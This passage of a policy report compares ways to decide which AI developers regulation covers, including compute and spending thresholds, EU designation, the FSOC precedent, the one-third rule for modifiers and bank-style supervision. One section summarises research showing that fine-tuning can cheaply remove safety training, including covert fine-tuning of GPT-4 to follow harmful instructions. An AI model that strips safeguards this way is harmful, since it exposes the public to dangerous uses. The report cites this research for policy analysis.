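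*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. In April 2025, this would have cut the number of models above the threshold from about 30 to two. The reduction would be temporary, because even the low end of the 2028 forecast has 45 models above 10^26, more than the existing threshold covered in April 2025. The change would also release the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples from its systemic-risk duties, even though the model would be no less dangerous.

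California changes its definitions more slowly by design, because its legislature kept that power for itself. A bill passed during 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every nine months, it would fall by a factor of 2.5 over the twelve months of 2027. New York and Illinois also wrote their figures into statute, so changing them would ordinarily take another bill.

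The EU's faster procedure has not yet led to a faster change. A threshold that adjusted automatically would avoid the delay. It could, for instance, cover every training run within a factor of ten of the largest so far. But developers would need to know how large their competitors' training runs were, which competitors often keep secret, and a rival's announcement could change a developer's duties halfway through a run.

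### Covering firms by what they spend

Ball and Ramakrishnan would identify the firms at the frontier rather than the models that are dangerous. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only spending on broadly capable models counts, so a car maker's spending on engines would not. They offer the figure as an illustration and would also consider a test based on compute spending alone.

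They argue in part that some important risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. Two models might be safe separately but dangerous together, if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other has learned unpublished details about biological weapons. Duties that apply to the whole firm can cover all these risks. They also spare the regulator from deciding when an updated model counts as a new one.

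They also argue that firms change more slowly than models, so legislators would rarely need to adjust a spending threshold. Recent figures only partly support this. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its compute spending is growing fourfold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs grew in the years up to 2024. A $1 billion threshold might have missed Anthropic in 2023, depending on its other costs and its plans, but is now far below what the company spends.

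A spending threshold keeps excluding smaller firms for longer than a compute threshold does. A training run of 10^26 operations gets cheaper every year, so more small firms can afford one, but nearly all of them remain unable to spend $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see this as a benefit for the regulator, which would have few firms to watch and could assign its scarce experts to them.

The drawback of this approach is that it leaves out some developers. The start-up in the earlier example spent about $225 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It could train four such models in a year and still spend less than $1 billion on compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities may spread to many firms behind the frontier, and that their approach alone would then be inadequate. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those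 firms. They suggest heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure, and doubt that strict controls on possessing powerful models would work without close international coordination.

They also accept that a law could combine the two approaches by using a compute threshold to select firms and then regulating each firm as a whole. The three state laws nearly do this, but they use revenue where the Carnegie proposal would use spending.

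Revenue is the weaker measure of danger. It shows whether a firm can pay for audits and lawyers, and gives some idea of how many people use its products. But a developer may earn almost nothing from a powerful model that anyone can download, and has no sales of a model it keeps for internal research. Revenue also usually comes after the model, while research spending comes before it. The $500 million test is therefore a reasonable way to decide which firms should bear the cost of an annual audit, but it is poor at identifying the models that need one.

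## How an authority brings in a firm by decision

A compute threshold leaves out some dangerous models, and designation lets an authority add them one at a time. The EU's AI Act includes this power and a procedure for exempting harmless models. The United States has had a similar power over financial companies since 2010, with a much longer record of use.

### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51*, a model enters the Act's systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Passing 10^25 FLOP creates a rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities.

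Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer of the earlier model with 400 billion parameters must include evidence in its notification to the Commission that the model is above the threshold. The developer may also argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If training had gone badly, for instance, it could submit test scores far below those of the leading models. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not well enough supported, it must reject them, and the model stays in the tier. The article sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

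The threshold therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. The developer must show that a model above 10^25 FLOP does not belong in the tier, and any doubt counts against the developer. For a model below that figure, the Commission must make the case for inclusion.

Rebuttal could also reduce the effects of the threshold becoming outdated. As the training compute of the most advanced models rises further above 10^25 FLOP, more developers will be able to say truthfully that their models no longer match them. But the Commission would have to judge each claim, and rebuttal under the Act is meant only for exceptional cases.

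The Commission can designate the model with 70 billion parameters even though it is below the threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act's enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* describes these alerts as an addition to monitoring by the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can also designate a model whose developer should have notified it but didn't, so a developer gains little by staying silent if the Commission finds out.

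For a model below the threshold, the Commission must consider the criteria reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII* (2024). Some concern the model's size and training: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Others concern the model's capabilities and use, including its test results, autonomy, access to tools, and numbers of business and individual users. These discretionary criteria also include a numerical threshold, because the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users there.

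These criteria cover much of what training compute doesn't measure, such as a distilled model's abilities and a popular model's reach. But the annex doesn't weight the criteria, so a developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model. The Commission can also update the criteria through secondary legislation.

A developer whose model the Commission has designated on these criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give detailed, objective reasons that have arisen since the decision. If it thinks the Commission misjudged the original evidence, it must go to court. After an unsuccessful reassessment, it must wait another six months before asking again.

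The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. No known official source confirms that the Commission has designated a model or accepted a rebuttal. The Commission has prepared for such decisions. European Commission (2025) describes six expert reports on how to categorise models and decide when they pose systemic risks. We can still only guess how well the procedure works when a large company resists, and the best available evidence comes from American finance.

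### Financial companies that were not banks

During the 2008 financial crisis, trouble at the insurer AIG and the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers spread through the financial system or led to government rescues. The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* explains that regulators generally did not effectively supervise the soundness of these companies as whole groups. In 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The company must then meet requirements on capital, ready cash and risk management, and plan for its own orderly failure.

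FSOC may designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten the country's financial stability. The law lists ten factors to consider, such as how much the company has borrowed and how heavily it relies on short-term funding, and lets FSOC add other risk-related factors. The law sets no minimum size, and its one fixed threshold is that at least 85% of the company's revenue or assets must come from, or relate to, financial activities. If a company organises itself to evade designation, FSOC can put its financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision.

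FSOC can designate a company only if two-thirds of its voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, vote to do so. GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014), an audit by Congress's investigators, describes three stages of analysis before the final vote. FSOC first checked many companies against uniform numerical thresholds, although it could also pick companies that the thresholds missed. It then studied the selected companies using mainly public and regulatory information. It told companies that they were under review and invited them to respond only in the third stage.

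FSOC designated four companies in this way. Three were insurers, and the fourth was the finance arm of General Electric (GE), a manufacturer of jet engines and power turbines.

| Company | Designated | Released | How the designation ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote, with three members opposed |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Unanimous FSOC vote |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
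| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling; appeal dropped in January 2018 |

Critics found the selection uneven. Financial Advisor's *Once Feared on Wall Street, Dodd-Frank's Watchdog Is in Retreat* notes that AIG received the label even though it had shrunk since the crisis, while Berkshire Hathaway and BlackRock, the world's largest money manager, did not. Outsiders could not easily check the reasons for each choice, though they may have been good. GAO found that FSOC's public documents did not always give its full reasons. FSOC had also kept no central record of how long each stage took or how many staff worked on it, and had assessed companies only for the effects of their distress, not for their activities.

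### MetLife's victory in court

FSOC told MetLife in July 2013 that it was under review. Over the following year, FSOC staff met the company's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. FSOC proposed a designation in September 2014 and held a hearing in November. In December, 17 months after the first notice, it voted 9 to 1 to designate the company, and MetLife then sued.

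American judges must uphold a designation that has a rational basis, even if they would have decided differently. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Collyer (2016) nevertheless cancelled MetLife's designation because FSOC had departed from its own guidance without admitting it and had refused to consider costs.

In its 2012 guidance, FSOC grouped the law's ten factors into six categories and explained that three of the categories measured a company's vulnerability to distress. In MetLife's case, FSOC assumed distress had already happened and used all six categories to assess the consequences. It told the court that its approach had not changed. Judge Collyer disagreed, and pointed out that an agency may change its interpretation of the law only if it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons.

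The guidance had also defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. To show that MetLife's failure would pose such a threat, FSOC added up other institutions' exposures to the company, but Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction". FSOC had counted gross amounts, without subtracting $48.7 billion in collateral, and had not estimated the resulting losses or identified the institutions that would suffer them.

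FSOC argued that the law did not require it to weigh the costs of designation. Collyer held that it did, relying on a 2015 Supreme Court decision against the Environmental Protection Agency. MetLife had claimed that supervision would cost it billions of dollars and might make it more likely to fail. FSOC had no answer, and would have struggled to produce one because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the standards for designated insurers. The European Commission is better placed to assess costs, since the AI Act already lists the duties that follow designation.

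Collyer rejected MetLife's argument that it was ineligible because the law counted only financial activities in the United States. More than 30% of the company's assets and 25% of its revenue were abroad, so excluding them would have put it below the 85% threshold. A law that grants discretion must still define which firms it covers, and a company with enough at stake will contest that definition as well as the decision.

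FSOC lost mostly because of guidance on designating companies that the law had not required it to issue. Publishing criteria gives firms some of the certainty of a fixed threshold, but it also lets them go to court if the authority departs from any of those criteria. FSOC could have avoided part of the problem by openly revising its guidance before it designated MetLife.

No higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning. The government appealed, but the court of appeals paused the case in 2017 while the new Trump administration reviewed the designation process. In January 2018 the government and MetLife agreed to end the appeal, according to Law360's *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight*. That was four and a half years after FSOC's first notice.

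### How GE Capital shrank its way out

FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) recounts the original case for designating GE Capital. The company had $43 billion of commercial paper outstanding, more than any other issuer in the United States. If investors had refused to renew this short-term debt, GE Capital might have had to sell assets quickly, pushing down the prices of similar assets at other institutions. Many of those investors were money market funds, where losses could have started a run. GE Capital responded to designation by changing its business.

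In early 2015 the company began meeting regulators' staff to discuss its planned changes and how far they would reduce the risk. It then sold about $272 billion of assets, more than half its total, and cut its use of short-term funding by 86%, according to Mondaq's *FSOC Rescinds Systemically Important Designation of GE Capital*. It also gave up its American banks and stopped lending to consumers and small businesses in the United States. In March 2016 it asked FSOC to rescind its designation, and three months later FSOC agreed unanimously.

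The Federal Reserve gave GE Capital until January 2018 to meet some of its new requirements, which let the company focus on shrinking instead of complying with rules it expected would stop applying to it. The Bipartisan Policy Center called this a kind of "suspended designation". An authority that applies a fixed duty to every firm above a threshold usually cannot give one firm extra time in this way.

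American Banker's *GE Capital No Longer a Systemic Threat* called GE's decision the most prominent success regulators had had in encouraging large conglomerates to break up, but added that it might be a one-off. Nobody can say how much GE would have sold without the designation. Other companies bought the assets, and GE turned its consumer finance unit into a separate business. These changes reduced reliance on one vulnerable company, as FSOC had wanted, but total risk probably fell by less.

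### Guidance that changed with the president

In April 2017 President Trump ordered the Treasury Secretary to review the designation process and, except in an emergency, not to vote for any new designation in the meantime. This stopped all new designations, because none can pass without the Secretary's vote (Dechert, *And Then There Was One*, 2017). That September FSOC released AIG over the objections of the heads of the three agencies responsible for deposit insurance, consumer protection and housing finance (Regulation Tomorrow, *Another SIFI designation falls*, 2017). Prudential, the last designated company, lost its designation in October 2018.

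FSOC has since rewritten its guidance twice and proposed a third revision. Federal Register (2026) describes the proposal and the earlier versions. The legal test for designation stayed the same throughout.

| Guidance | What counts as a threat to stability | Tries rules for whole activities first | Weighs costs and benefits | Assesses the likelihood of distress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Significant damage to the economy | No | No | Yes, as Collyer read it |
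| 2019 | Severe damage to the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | No | No | No |
| 2026 proposal | Severe damage to the economy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the activities-based approach in the 2019 guidance, FSOC first asks existing regulators to deal with a risky practice wherever it occurs, and considers a single company only if that fails. The Biden administration's 2023 guidance dropped this order. It also dropped the promise to assess the likelihood of distress, which removed one of the grounds on which MetLife had won. The 2023 guidance omitted any weighing of costs, so a newly designated company could still have used another of MetLife's arguments.

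FSOC designated no companies between December 2019 and July 2024, the period covered by *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) from CIGFO, a group of federal inspectors general. FSOC's designations committee never met during that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had selected no company for designation. The inspectors general suggested changing the charter so that the committee would meet only when a company was under in-depth review.

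The 2026 proposal largely restores the 2019 approach and adds a step. After a preliminary evaluation, FSOC would identify what the company or its regulators could do to remove the threat, and would generally expect them to do it within 180 days. This would give companies GE Capital's way out before designation instead of after it. The step would work best if companies expected FSOC to designate those that did nothing. They have little reason to expect that under this proposal, because it would make Federal Reserve supervision of such companies "all but impossible", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026).

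The proposal also has FSOC consider whether regulation burdens growth enough to endanger stability. FSOC concedes that the extra steps may delay action against a real threat, and that another change of approach may add to market uncertainty. It was still working on the final text in July 2026, according to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), an account of FSOC's September meeting, mentions no vote on the proposal.

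### Did the power fail?

It is easy to argue that FSOC's designation power has failed. FSOC has designated no company since December 2014 and has had none under designation since October 2018. It lost the only case that reached a ruling. Two administrations of different parties wrote opposite guidance under the same statute, so a company planning its funding for ten years can't tell which standard will apply. Treasury's own 2017 review, as EY summarises it, found that FSOC had turned to designation too quickly, without adequate analysis or consultation with other regulators.

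Another objection is that designating individual firms is the wrong method even when an authority does it well. When an authority designates one insurer but not its competitors, customers and business can move to the competitors for reasons unrelated to safety. In the 2026 proposal, this is a reason to regulate activities across the industry instead. The argument is persuasive for risks that many companies share, but less so for GE Capital, whose danger came largely from its own size and the way it funded itself.

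Defenders can point out that a designation should end when the danger does. FSOC must review each one every year, and GE Capital's release shows the review working as Congress intended. The power also reached companies that bank thresholds would have missed, including an insurer at the centre of the last crisis and the finance arm of a manufacturer. Some companies may have kept their risks down to avoid designation, so an empty list does not prove that the power had no effect. The inspectors general reported that other FSOC committees continued to monitor threats while the designations committee was idle, and that member agencies thought FSOC could still do its job.

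The deterrence argument is hard to test, and it weakened once companies could see that FSOC was unlikely to act. GE Capital provides better evidence of the power's effect, because it changed the features that FSOC had criticised and then asked to be released from designation on that basis. Only one of the four designated companies did this, so the effect was modest. The swings in guidance are a more serious fault, because they show that Congress had left the decision to whoever ran the Treasury and that a designation could depend as much on an election as on a company's risks.

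An AI regulator would have less time than FSOC did. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every nine months, that compute falls by a factor of about 3.7 in the 17 months FSOC took to designate MetLife. By the time an authority had designated a model, many other developers might be able to build one as capable. An insurer's balance sheet changes more slowly, so a long investigation is still useful when it ends.

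AI developers would also have fewer ways to get a designation lifted. GE Capital could sell assets, but a developer can't reduce the parameters, data or compute that went into a finished model. It can limit who uses the model and which tools the model can access, and both count under Annex XIII. A designation based on those factors would give the developer a reason to reduce risk. If the designation were based on the size of the training run, the developer could do little except withdraw the model or wait for more advanced models to appear.

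## Developers who modify other firms' models

Fixed thresholds and case-by-case decisions are both easiest to apply when developers are few and large, but downstream developers are numerous and often small. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, estimate that there are thousands of them and expect the number to grow. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosts more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. A supervisor that spent 20 working days a year on each of 18,000 firms would need more than 1,600 staff.

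A compute threshold needs far fewer staff than supervisory discretion, but it misses most modifications because they use so little compute. Researchers have undone the safety training of open models at low cost while largely preserving their abilities. Others covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface until it followed harmful instructions. A third group found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards.

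Modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a study of techniques for improving finished models, in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many raised them more than a twentyfold increase would have. Some, such as better prompting, use no training compute.

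This evidence comes mainly from experiments. Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of a modified model causing harm, perhaps because it is hard to trace harm to a modification.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's "provider", roughly the developer that releases it under its own name. Under the Act, a firm can modify a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that firm becomes the new model's provider. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

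The Commission chose a relative figure so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Suppose the original developer trained P parameters on D tokens, and the modifier trains all of them on another M tokens. By the formula for dense models, the modifier passes the line when

6 × P × M > (6 × P × D) / 3, or M > D / 3.

The number of parameters cancels out, so what matters is how much new data the modifier uses.

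Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 12.5 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of which is 10^25 FLOP. The table compares two modifications of such a model, with chip time calculated at the rates assumed earlier.

| | Small modification | Large modification |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 10^22 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Share of the original | 0.03% | 40% |
| New data | 4 billion tokens | 5 trillion tokens |
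| Chip time | $11,000 | $13.5 million |
| Does the modifier become a provider? | Not on compute alone | Yes, in the ordinary case |

The chemistry firm could make the small modification by training the model on 4 billion tokens, or about 400,000 scientific papers. This would take a thousandth of the compute needed to cross the threshold.

The large modifier's documentation, copyright policy and data summary need to cover only its own changes. But the original model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission presumes that the new one has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must therefore notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

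For modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. In the example, this lowers the threshold from 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. For the earlier model with 70 billion parameters, the threshold falls from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, more than sixty times lower. A small firm's duties can therefore depend on whether another company discloses the original model's compute.

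The Commission first considered a much stricter rule. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* describes a draft that set the threshold for modifiers at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, regardless of the original model's size. That much compute costs less than $4,000 in chip time, and the chemistry firm would have exceeded the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the final rule's threshold today, but it expects that number to rise and may change its approach.

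It is less clear whether a firm that uses 10^22 FLOP to remove a model's safeguards becomes a provider. Removing them could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is the Commission's underlying test. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that factors other than compute can make a modifier a provider. In its FAQ, however, the European Commission assures modifiers that they become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with using more than one third of the original model's training compute. It also wants a case-by-case assessment. The Commission therefore keeps discretion over the modifications that cause most concern, despite the fixed threshold.

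A study for the Commission's research centre gives little support for using compute as the test. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of a given amount of compute depends on the modification method. Low-rank adaptation, for example, trains only a small set of added parameters and uses less compute than retraining the whole model. Removing skills or knowledge is also much easier than adding them. They concluded that regulators would need experiments on each common method before they could set a reliable compute threshold.

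Pacchiardi and colleagues would prefer to test both models on several broad abilities and add up the differences in their scores. If the scores on four abilities change by 0, 1, 0 and 2 points, the distance between the models is 3, and a regulator would decide how large a distance makes a new model. But this measure would largely miss the chemistry firm's modification, because it is designed to ignore improvements confined to a few tasks, and a model that stops refusing dangerous requests may keep the same abilities. They recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities do not, and leave the measurement of tendencies to later work.

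### Whose compute the states count

California and New York have no separate rule for modifiers. Both states' laws count material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", but neither specifies who must have built the earlier model.

In the text published by the New York State Senate, as in California's, whether a firm is a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use". If only the modifier's own compute counts, the chemistry firm is not a frontier developer, whatever model it starts from. If the compute used to train the original model also counts, the firm becomes one as soon as it fine-tunes any open model above the threshold, and must publish a report and disclose incidents.

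The words "the person has used" support the first reading, but that reading leaves a gap. Suppose one company releases a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another trains it further with 2 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. But neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so neither has a frontier developer's duties.

New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, so a university laboratory could remove a model's safeguards for a study without being subject to the act.

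### Concessions for small firms in the EU

The EU also uses fixed figures to decide how much it requires of small firms. The original AI Act gave concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, extended many of these to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown the SME definition, and took effect on 27 July 2026. The mid-cap figures in the table come from the law firm Steptoe.

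| | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 750 |
| Finances | Turnover up to €50 million or balance sheet up to €43 million | Turnover up to €150 million or balance sheet up to €129 million |
| Technical documentation | Simplified form | Simplified form |
| Quality management | In proportion to size; some elements simplified if the firm has no partner or linked enterprises | In proportion to size |
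| Maximum fine | The lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum | The same, except for prohibited practices |

For many breaches, fines are capped at 3% of turnover or €15 million. The higher limit applies to large companies and the lower one now applies to mid-caps, so a mid-cap with €100 million in turnover faces at most €3 million. The Parliament and Council wanted to ease the transition from SME to larger company, which should reduce the incentive to stay small that Douglas and Land Pejoska described. The sudden rise in the cap now comes at 750 employees instead of 250.

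Few of these concessions help a firm that modifies a general-purpose model. The simplified documentation and quality management apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and the Omnibus postponed the main duties for such systems until December 2027 or later. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models or amend Article 101, which governs fines on the providers of those models and has no lower cap for small firms. If a modifier with €3 million in revenue became a provider, its maximum fine would be €15 million, five times its revenue, although the Commission must keep any fine it imposes proportionate.

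The evidence on what compliance costs small developers is weak. The European Parliament and Council justify the Omnibus partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected", which they attribute to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities. They relied partly on consultations with stakeholders, and companies have an interest in reporting high costs when legislators are considering lighter rules. The legislators were also defending a decision to simplify the rules. They mention data showing that compulsory AI training for staff burdened smaller firms in particular, but give no amounts.

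Researchers with less at stake are not much more precise. In a study published by the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues write that testing whether a modification has significantly changed a model "may be moderately burdensome". Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research organisation, are open to regulating some modifiers, but accept that regulation often burdens smaller firms disproportionately and could drive some out of the market.

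None of this measures the cost of compliance, but a hypothetical cost shows how the burden varies with the size of the modification. If an evaluation cost $50,000, it would add 0.4% to the cost of the large modification in the example, but it would cost the chemistry firm more than four times what it spent on chips.

### Supervising the risky modifications

A proportionate supervisor would ask very little of most modifiers and save its attention for modifications likely to be dangerous. Williams and colleagues sketch a filter that could do this. A firm would face duties only if it had modified a model that the law already covered, and only if it met one of two further conditions:

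- It had significantly altered the model's safeguards, intentionally or knowingly.
- It had other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk. The original developer might have warned against such a change, for example, or the model might have become much better at tasks in a dangerous field.

A firm caught by the filter would have to register and show either that its changes did not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective precautions, such as confining the model to a restricted environment. If the filter selected 2% of 18,000 firms, a supervisor with about 33 staff could spend 20 days a year on each.

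The chemistry firm would meet the first condition if it had deliberately trained the model to stop refusing requests. If the safeguards had weakened by accident, the firm might meet neither condition, because it would not know. A firm that never tests its model could therefore escape the filter. One remedy is to require anyone who modifies a covered model to run a short standard test of its safeguards before and after the modification, and to report any serious incidents. The original developer or the supervisor could supply the test to keep costs down.

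Small firms might reasonably object that they can't predict how a supervisor will judge them. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) stresses that operators must anticipate when a change will trigger new duties. A firm can calculate whether the one-third rule applies before it starts modifying a model. Williams and colleagues concede that general criteria create more uncertainty about who is covered.

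The objection is weak for deliberate changes to safeguards, because a firm knows whether it has made them. It is stronger against a test of "unacceptable" risk, which could leave a twelve-person firm paying lawyers to interpret the term. A supervisor could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of modifications it regards as safe and answering questions in advance. It could also order corrections before imposing fines, so that an honest misjudgement would not ruin a small firm. These measures would leave some uncertainty, but so does the one-third rule, since compute is only an indication.

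### Duties on the original developer

The alternative is to make the original developer responsible for what others might do with its model. It has more money and expertise than most modifiers, and the supervisor would have far fewer firms to watch. Williams and colleagues expect duties on the original developer to be necessary, and would add duties on modifiers only if serious risks remained. The law could require the original developer to test how modifications change its model, check who its customers are, and monitor or limit fine-tuning. It could also require a safety margin, so that the model stays safe after likely modifications.

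New York's law may already require some of this. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from deploying a model, and deployment includes making the model available to others for modification, so a large frontier developer's safety framework should arguably cover modifications. But the law also lets the developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

EU law gives original developers ways to shift duties onto others. Under the Omnibus, a firm that turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one can demand documents, information about known failures and technical access from the original provider. The original provider need not comply if it has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The Commission's guidelines also let a developer outside the EU exclude its model from the European market. A firm that then builds the model into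 a product for sale in Europe becomes the model's provider, even if it has not trained anything.

Strict duties on the original developer can also harm the firms they are meant to spare. A developer that is responsible for every modification may forbid useful ones or store conversations for long periods to check on its customers. Placing the duties on the original developer would also strengthen the largest companies' hold on the market and leave the supervisor unable to act directly against a modifier that got past the developer's controls.

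Many of these controls work only while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can no longer monitor modifications or withdraw access, so its last chance to act is before release. A hundred trial modifications on the chemistry firm's scale, at $11,000 each, would cost $1.1 million in chip time, about 3% of the cost of training the original model. These trials could reveal dangerous modifications but could not rule them out. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for setting a limit in advance on how far fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon.

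## How bank-style supervision scales scrutiny to risk

Once a law defines which developers it covers, someone must decide how closely to watch each of them. Bank supervisors make the same kind of decision about banks in a repeating cycle. A bank files reports, examiners inspect it, and the supervisor rates it and orders corrections. The rating affects how much attention the bank gets in the next cycle.

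### One cycle at a bank

A hypothetical American bank with $4 billion in assets has doubled its lending to property developers in two years. The growth first appears in the quarterly financial reports it files. These reports involve little judgement, but they don't show whether the new loans are sound.

Examiners then inspect the bank. They read a sample of loan files and find that many of the property valuations are two years old. They also find that the risk manager reports to the head of lending, whose bonus depends on making loans. The examiners use these facts to form an opinion about whether the managers can control the risks they have taken on, and supervisors rely on such opinions more than they used to. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) explains that an examination was once typically a yearly snapshot of the quality of a bank's loans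 and other assets. Since the 1990s supervisors have also assessed how a bank manages risk, and at large banks this takes up much of their contact with managers.

The examiners score the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They also give it an overall rating, which is not a simple average of the six. The invented bank might get a 2 for capital, a 3 for management and a 3 overall. The public never sees these ratings, but a bad one can raise what the bank pays for deposit insurance.

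The supervisor then requires corrections, most often through a confidential notice that describes a problem and usually sets a timetable for fixing it. The bank might have six months to revalue the properties and let the risk manager report directly to the board. It drafts a plan, and the supervisor approves it and checks progress. If the bank is slow, the supervisor can issue a public order, impose a fine, or restrict the bank's growth, dividends and mergers.

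A supervisor can also demand more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In a regular review, euro-area supervisors assess a bank's business model, governance, and risks to its capital and liquidity, and then set a capital requirement for that bank on top of the legal minimum. If the invented bank had $3 billion of assets after weighting for risk, two extra percentage points would require another $60 million of capital. The supervisor's opinion of the bank's management therefore affects how much capital the bank must hold, and the bank can reduce that amount by becoming safer.

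### A lighter cycle for small banks

American examiners visit state-chartered banks every 12 months, or every 18 if the bank is small and in good health, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets, along with some others, and leaves the rest to national authorities. Which authority supervises a bank therefore depends largely on a fixed threshold, but supervisors use their judgement to decide how intensive the supervision is.

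Hirtle and colleagues measured the intensity of supervision using confidential records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spent their time between 2006 and 2014. Banks with overall ratings of 3 to 5 received two to three times as many hours as highly rated ones. But size, complexity and type of bank alone explained 47% of the variation in hours. Adding the bank's business mix, performance and rating raised this only to 53%. In about 40% of cases, supervisors logged no hours against the individual bank. In many of these cases, a single team looked after that bank along with others. The banks without logged hours had average assets of $1.1 billion, compared with $22.1 billion for the others.

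So scrutiny follows size more closely than the phrase "risk-based supervision" suggests. That may be sensible in banking, where a large bank's failure usually does more damage than a small bank's. An AI supervisor that did the same would spend nearly all its time on the largest laboratories and would hardly look at the twelve-person chemistry firm, even if the firm had removed a model's safeguards.

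### What changes when supervisors look harder, or stop

Supervisors pay more attention to troubled banks, so a simple comparison would make it seem that attention causes trouble. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by using differences between the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, whose boundaries have stayed the same since 1913 although much of the banking business has moved. In December 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, and the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion would be among the most important in St Louis but not in New York.

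Banks in roughly the top five of their district received more than twice the supervisory hours that their other characteristics predicted. Hirtle and colleagues compared them with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. The closely watched banks had bad-loan ratios 15% to 25% lower, which means 1.5% to 1.7% of their loans were in trouble if the figure at a comparable bank was 2%. Their earnings were steadier, especially in downturns. They were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours goes with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings.

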